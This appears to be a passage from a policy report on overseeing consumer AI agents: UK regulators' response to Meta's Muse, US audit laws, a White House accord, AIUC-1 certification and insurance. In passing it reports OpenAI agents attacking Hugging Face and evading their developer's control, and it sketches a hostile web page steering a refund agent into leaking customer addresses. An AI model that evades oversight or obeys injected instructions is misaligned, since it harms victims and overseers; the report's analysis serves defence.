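Four UK regulators share responsibility for an agent like Muse: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the ICO, which regulates data protection; and Ofcom, which regulates communications. They work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) says businesses should consider how people give an agent permission to act, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how customers can put things right.

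In a joint letter to ministers published on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) said it expects companies launching such products to approach the regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and assess later changes against the same requirements. The regulators complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

Three of the four published statements on the day of the launch. The CMA (2026) wrote that consumer law applies to Muse as it does to any other product, so what Meta tells customers must be clear and its terms must be fair. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that Meta had changed its British terms after talks with the CMA and must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. The terms still allow for Muse being inaccurate or failing to finish a task as intended. It isn't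 clear whether the usual protections for card payments cover purchases made through an AI platform. A user who approved the wrong order may also find it hard to blame the agent.

The ICO secured a voluntary arrangement under which Meta monitors Muse and reports to the regulator as the product develops. The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said this would let it scrutinise the technology, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Regular reports may alert the ICO to another disclosed address before the same thing happens to many people, but only after it has happened to the first person.

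The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A company that calls itself a technology provider is not exempt if its product gives financial advice or provides payment services. Whether it needs FCA authorisation depends on what the agent does. The FCA worries most about agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

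As a result, the American version of Muse can look at a user's bank balances, investments and mortgage and give personal guidance, but the British version can't. Meta told Reuters that it would connect Muse to British banking services only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed. A British user who connects an email account may still expose the bank statements that arrive there.

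Meta also declined an offer to test Muse in the FCA's sandbox, where companies try out products under the regulator's supervision. According to Media Drum World, the FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, told WIRED that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had disclosed its plans only the month before.

Another agent did use the sandbox. Days before the Muse launch, it bought nine pizzas from Papa John's through Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer. The agent worked under a mandate agreed with the bank, which capped spending per transaction and per month, and it never received the customer's security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no built-in spending cap for the agent. The pizza order shows that a bank can enforce a limit on somebody's personal agent, though it proves little about safety.

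### Why a new tool may need a fresh assessment

An agent's legal position can change even if its name and general purpose stay the same. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending. If an update lets it recommend loans or help with applications, its provider may become a credit broker, which requires authorisation. Similarly, an agent that gains access to an inbox starts processing information about everyone who has written to its user, including people who have never heard of the product.

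The law firm Ashurst warns that an agent collecting results from several websites might count as a search engine under Britain's online safety law. Its provider would then have to assess the risk that users encounter fraud and other illegal content, or that children encounter harmful content.

Reassessment also makes technical sense because tools can be dangerous in combination. The refund agent has five tools, and adding a web browser would create five new pairs. Even while checking a manufacturer's website for fault reports, the agent could encounter a hostile page with instructions to use its order lookup tool and type customers' addresses into a form. Testing the browser alone would miss this risk, as would the tests the shop ran before adding it.

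Removing a safeguard can matter as much as adding a tool. If Muse stopped asking for approval before purchases, it would gain no new abilities, but its users would lose the chance to catch a mistake. William Malcolm of the ICO notes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that permissions that keep changing may create security risks. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

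A business that connects another company's agent may not control these changes, because many contracts let the supplier update its service freely. Legal 500 recommends that the contract list the permitted actions and data, and name the changes that require notice, testing or approval. For example, a retailer might let an agent check the status of orders but require a separate assessment before it can request refunds. The parties should also agree who can suspend a feature and what happens to actions already under way.

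### A formal gate or early engagement

A formal gate applies even to companies that prefer not to deal with a regulator. Britain's approach depends heavily on cooperation, and Meta turned down the sandbox, told the FCA of its plans about a month ahead and launched on its own schedule. A gate also makes the company collect its evidence before anyone is harmed. The CMA can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its global turnover, and in October it fined three companies a total of about £6 million for practices such as pre-ticked boxes and false deadlines, according to BCLP, a law firm. A fine would come too late to help a seller whose address has already leaked, though the threat of one may make Meta more careful.

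One argument for early engagement is that it can produce results sooner. British regulators obtained changes to Muse within weeks under existing laws, while the EU's high-risk duties will not begin until December 2027. British regulators' powers also cover uses that are not on a predefined list. Shopping and sending emails are not high-risk purposes under the AI Act, so Muse could probably be deployed in the EU without meeting the high-risk duties. British regulators can also review Muse again when Meta adds a feature, without first deciding whether the change was "substantial".

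Customer pressure may not be enough to discipline companies. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60 per cent of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake, but people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. The person harmed also may not use the product, as when Muse reads emails that someone else has sent to its user.

The experience with Muse favours a check that agents must pass before they are given the most serious powers. The firmest condition anyone obtained in Britain was the removal of access to bank accounts. It rested on financial law, which forbids companies to carry out regulated activities without authorisation, and the FCA can refuse that authorisation. The CMA and the ICO had no launch licence to withhold, and they obtained fairer terms and a promise of reports. But a check is worth much less if the company carries it out itself, as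 the maker of a recruitment agent will under the AI Act, because a regulator who asks awkward questions before the launch could well find more than a self-assessment does.

Both approaches also leave large areas uncovered. Loosemore complains that the British government has published no position on agents that use public services on people's behalf, such as one that fills in a benefit claim. Neither the AI Act nor British consumer law requires the kitchen shop to put a daily cap on its refund agent.

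## Independent audit, certification and insurance in the United States

In the United States, a company can launch an AI agent without a regulator's approval unless the agent does a job that laws already restrict. Otherwise, it is left to others, such as an auditor, an insurer or the company itself, to check whether the agent meets a safety condition. Two states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and a private company sells certification and insurance for agents.

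### The new audit rules

Only Illinois has made audits compulsory, through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). On 9 September, California's governor signed one bill that lets the state recognise expert auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) and another that requires AI auditors to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of outside audits.

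| Measure | Who is covered | What the auditor examines | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Whether the developer complied with the Act's safety requirements, and its internal controls | The developer publishes the findings, and the state may seek a fine |
| SB 813 (California) | Auditors who want state recognition | The risks of an AI system or model | Nothing automatic |
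| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone who audits AI controls required by state law, from 2029 | Internal controls, processes and systems | The auditor suggests remedies to the developer |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | A committee of the company's board sees that the problem is fixed |

None of the four allows a failed audit to stop a deployment. They also don't cover the kitchen shop's refund agent, though the accord and SB 315 may cover the developer of the model it runs on.

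### What an Illinois auditor can find

SB 315 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident may involve a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or one that evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both in July, but the damage to Hugging Face was far below those thresholds.

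From January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, and how it reviews the risks before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer chooses its own thresholds. Once a year, an outside auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

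If a developer's framework says that staff must stop a run when they can't explain an alert, the auditor can check the year's alerts to see whether they did. If the framework has no such rule, ignoring an alert doesn't breach it, although a good auditor could still criticise the omission when assessing internal controls. Knight Capital's compliance staff confirmed that the firm's existing controls worked but didn't notice that one was missing.

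Auditors will have better access than the METR and Redwood investigators had at OpenAI. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can restrict their note-taking, forbid them to copy documents, and require them to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

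A developer may release several models between two audits. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each release, but it writes that summary itself. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the published report may worry developers more than the fine.

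From January 2027, the Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore have gone unreported. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer only has to tell the state, so a victim such as Hugging Face could still be left to discover the attack on its own.

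Illinois SB 315 is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so other states may well copy it.

### California's optional audits

SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe the tests and measures they intend to use, and the agency must consider their expertise and conflicts of interest. The law includes an explicit provision that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system.

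Earlier versions of the bill gave certified developers legal protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), one version gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Another, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but is not conclusive.

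The legislature was right to drop the immunity, because it might have cost a customer harmed by an agent her claim on the basis of a certificate issued a year earlier, when the agent had different tools. But without the immunity, developers have less reason to buy an audit that the law doesn't require.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of the AI controls mandated by state law to register. The state can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules. An auditor's report must describe any deficiencies and list what the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the evidence. That list could be the most useful part of the report for a buyer, but the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the company under audit.

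A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee hearing that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. The objection is fair, since the law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But aviation and accounting developed many of their standards while people were already doing the work, and a register at least shows who is auditing AI.

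### The White House accord

The accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

1. Technical and operational controls, with monitoring of the model during training and deployment. These should ensure that models do not hack into other systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
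3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings.

The first layer addresses the breaches of 2026 more directly than the Illinois definition of catastrophe does, and companies can comply before 2028. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it has no enforcement mechanism. If a company's auditor finds that its sandbox leaks, the accord makes a committee of the company's own directors responsible for ensuring the leak is fixed, but gives no outside body the power to make them act.

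### How AIUC-1 works

A company that buys an agent can demand evidence that no law requires. Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (2026) argues that security audits became normal for cloud computing because large customers refused to sign contracts without them. Linford is an audit firm and would profit if the same happened with AI, but the history is a good reason to take private standards seriously.

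AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some depend on what the agent can do. To be certified, a company must prevent unauthorised actions, restrict unsafe use of tools, keep logs, name the people responsible and plan for failures.

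Certification combines an audit with product tests. An outside auditor accredited under the scheme reviews the company's policies and technical controls. The first such auditor was Schellman, an established security audit firm. Testers also attack the agent, for example with hidden instructions and with requests designed to make it misuse its tools or invent facts. The certificate lasts a year, but the standard calls for new tests at least every three months, much more often than Illinois will require audits.

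The results also help insurers decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. In February 2026, the voice technology company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification. A business can still deploy an uncertified agent, so certification is a condition of deployment only if customers or insurers require it.

### What insurers did for login security

Insurers have already made one security measure, multi-factor login, close to compulsory. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Around 2020, ransomware attackers, many of whom got in with stolen passwords, made cyber insurance much less profitable. According to the rating agency Fitch, American insurers' payouts and related legal costs on stand-alone cyber policies rose to 73 per cent of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42 per cent over the previous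 five years.

Insurers began to ask applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication for email, remote access and administrator accounts. A business that answered no might pay more, get less coverage for ransomware, or be unable to buy a policy. Many businesses needed insurance to win contracts, so they adopted multi-factor authentication.

Insurers' frequent reliance on signed forms was a weak point. In 2022, Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics maker that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but had used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Like the certificate signed by Knight Capital's chief executive, the form recorded the company's own account of its controls. Nobody had tested them, and Travelers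 found the gap only after the attack.

### Whether insurance can work for agents

Insurers have far fewer losses from agents to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers agents at 300 shops for a year and receives no claims. By the formula for clean test runs, the true claim rate could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 per cent a year. If a typical claim would cost $1 million, the expected cost per shop could be between almost nothing and $10,000 a year.

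The claims may also arrive together. If all 300 agents run on the same model, a thief who finds a message that fools one can try it on the rest. The insurer could then face $300 million in claims after collecting at most $3 million in premiums. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

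However, an insurer can require a control without knowing exactly how often it prevents a loss, as long as the insurer understands how the loss happens and can check that the control is in place. The shop's payment cap is a good candidate. With a limit of 2,000 euros a day and a weekly check of the accounts, the agent can pay out at most 14,000 euros between checks. If all 300 agents failed in the same week, the payments would total at most 4.2 million euros, so the insurer can estimate its worst case without any claims history. It should ask for a record of a refused test payment, because relying on a signed form would repeat the mistake made with login security.

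Insurance is much less helpful for harm done by messages, because nobody can calculate a worst case. Insurers therefore cap what they will pay, and a customer injured by a kettle that the agent called safe may have to recover anything above the cap from the shop. An insurer also has little financial reason to prevent harm for which its client isn't liable. No general law requires a business to insure its agent, so the least careful businesses can go without.

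### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who displeases a client may lose next year's work. Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. California's register has similar rules, and also bars auditors from checking their own work. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. The final version of AB 1405 omits an earlier draft's ban on taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

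In both states, the developer still selects the auditor. An experiment in India suggests this matters a great deal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they reported that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants cut their pollution.

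The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an agent's behaviour. Still, a state could copy the arrangement by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. This would not be hard to administer because there are only a few such developers, but there might not be enough qualified auditors who have never worked for any of them.

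An insurer has a different incentive because it loses money if it certifies a dangerous agent. This is the best argument for tying certification to insurance. The argument is weaker if the certifier transfers most of the risk to other insurers, since it then earns its fee whether or not the agent fails. The same company should not have the final say on the standard, the test results and the sale of the policy. Even a paid outsider is an improvement on some official schemes, since Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and makers of most high-risk AI systems in Europe will assess themselves.

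### Auditing a company or testing an agent

An audit of a developer covers how the company makes decisions, while a test covers what one agent does with one set of permissions. OpenAI could have satisfied an auditor on many points in June 2026, because it had a sandbox, a monitoring tool and on-call staff who investigated alerts. But somebody had to attack the package store to find the hole in it. An auditor could have learned from the alert records that staff could let a run continue after a serious alert, which a test of the store would not have revealed.

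An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further towards testing the product. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it called for standards for judging whether an AI system or model met California's legal requirements, and for higher standards that reflected the best emerging practice. The final law leaves each recognised auditor to propose its own methods.

AIUC-1 includes tests of the agent, but the tested version may differ from the one a customer uses. Suppose the kitchen shop buys a certified customer service agent that was tested with a tool that could refund up to 50 euros. The shop connects the agent to its main payment account, with no cap on refunds, and gives it access to old customer emails. The certificate is still genuine, but the agent can now take actions that nobody has tested. The maker might also switch the agent to a newer model a week after the quarterly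 tests.

The shop therefore has to run its own tests on the installed agent, covering the refund limit, the emergency stop and the agent's response to hidden instructions. An insurer or payment company could ask to see the results before letting the agent pay anyone. A shop with one agent could probably finish these checks in a day, but it could not come close to affording an audit of the model's developer.
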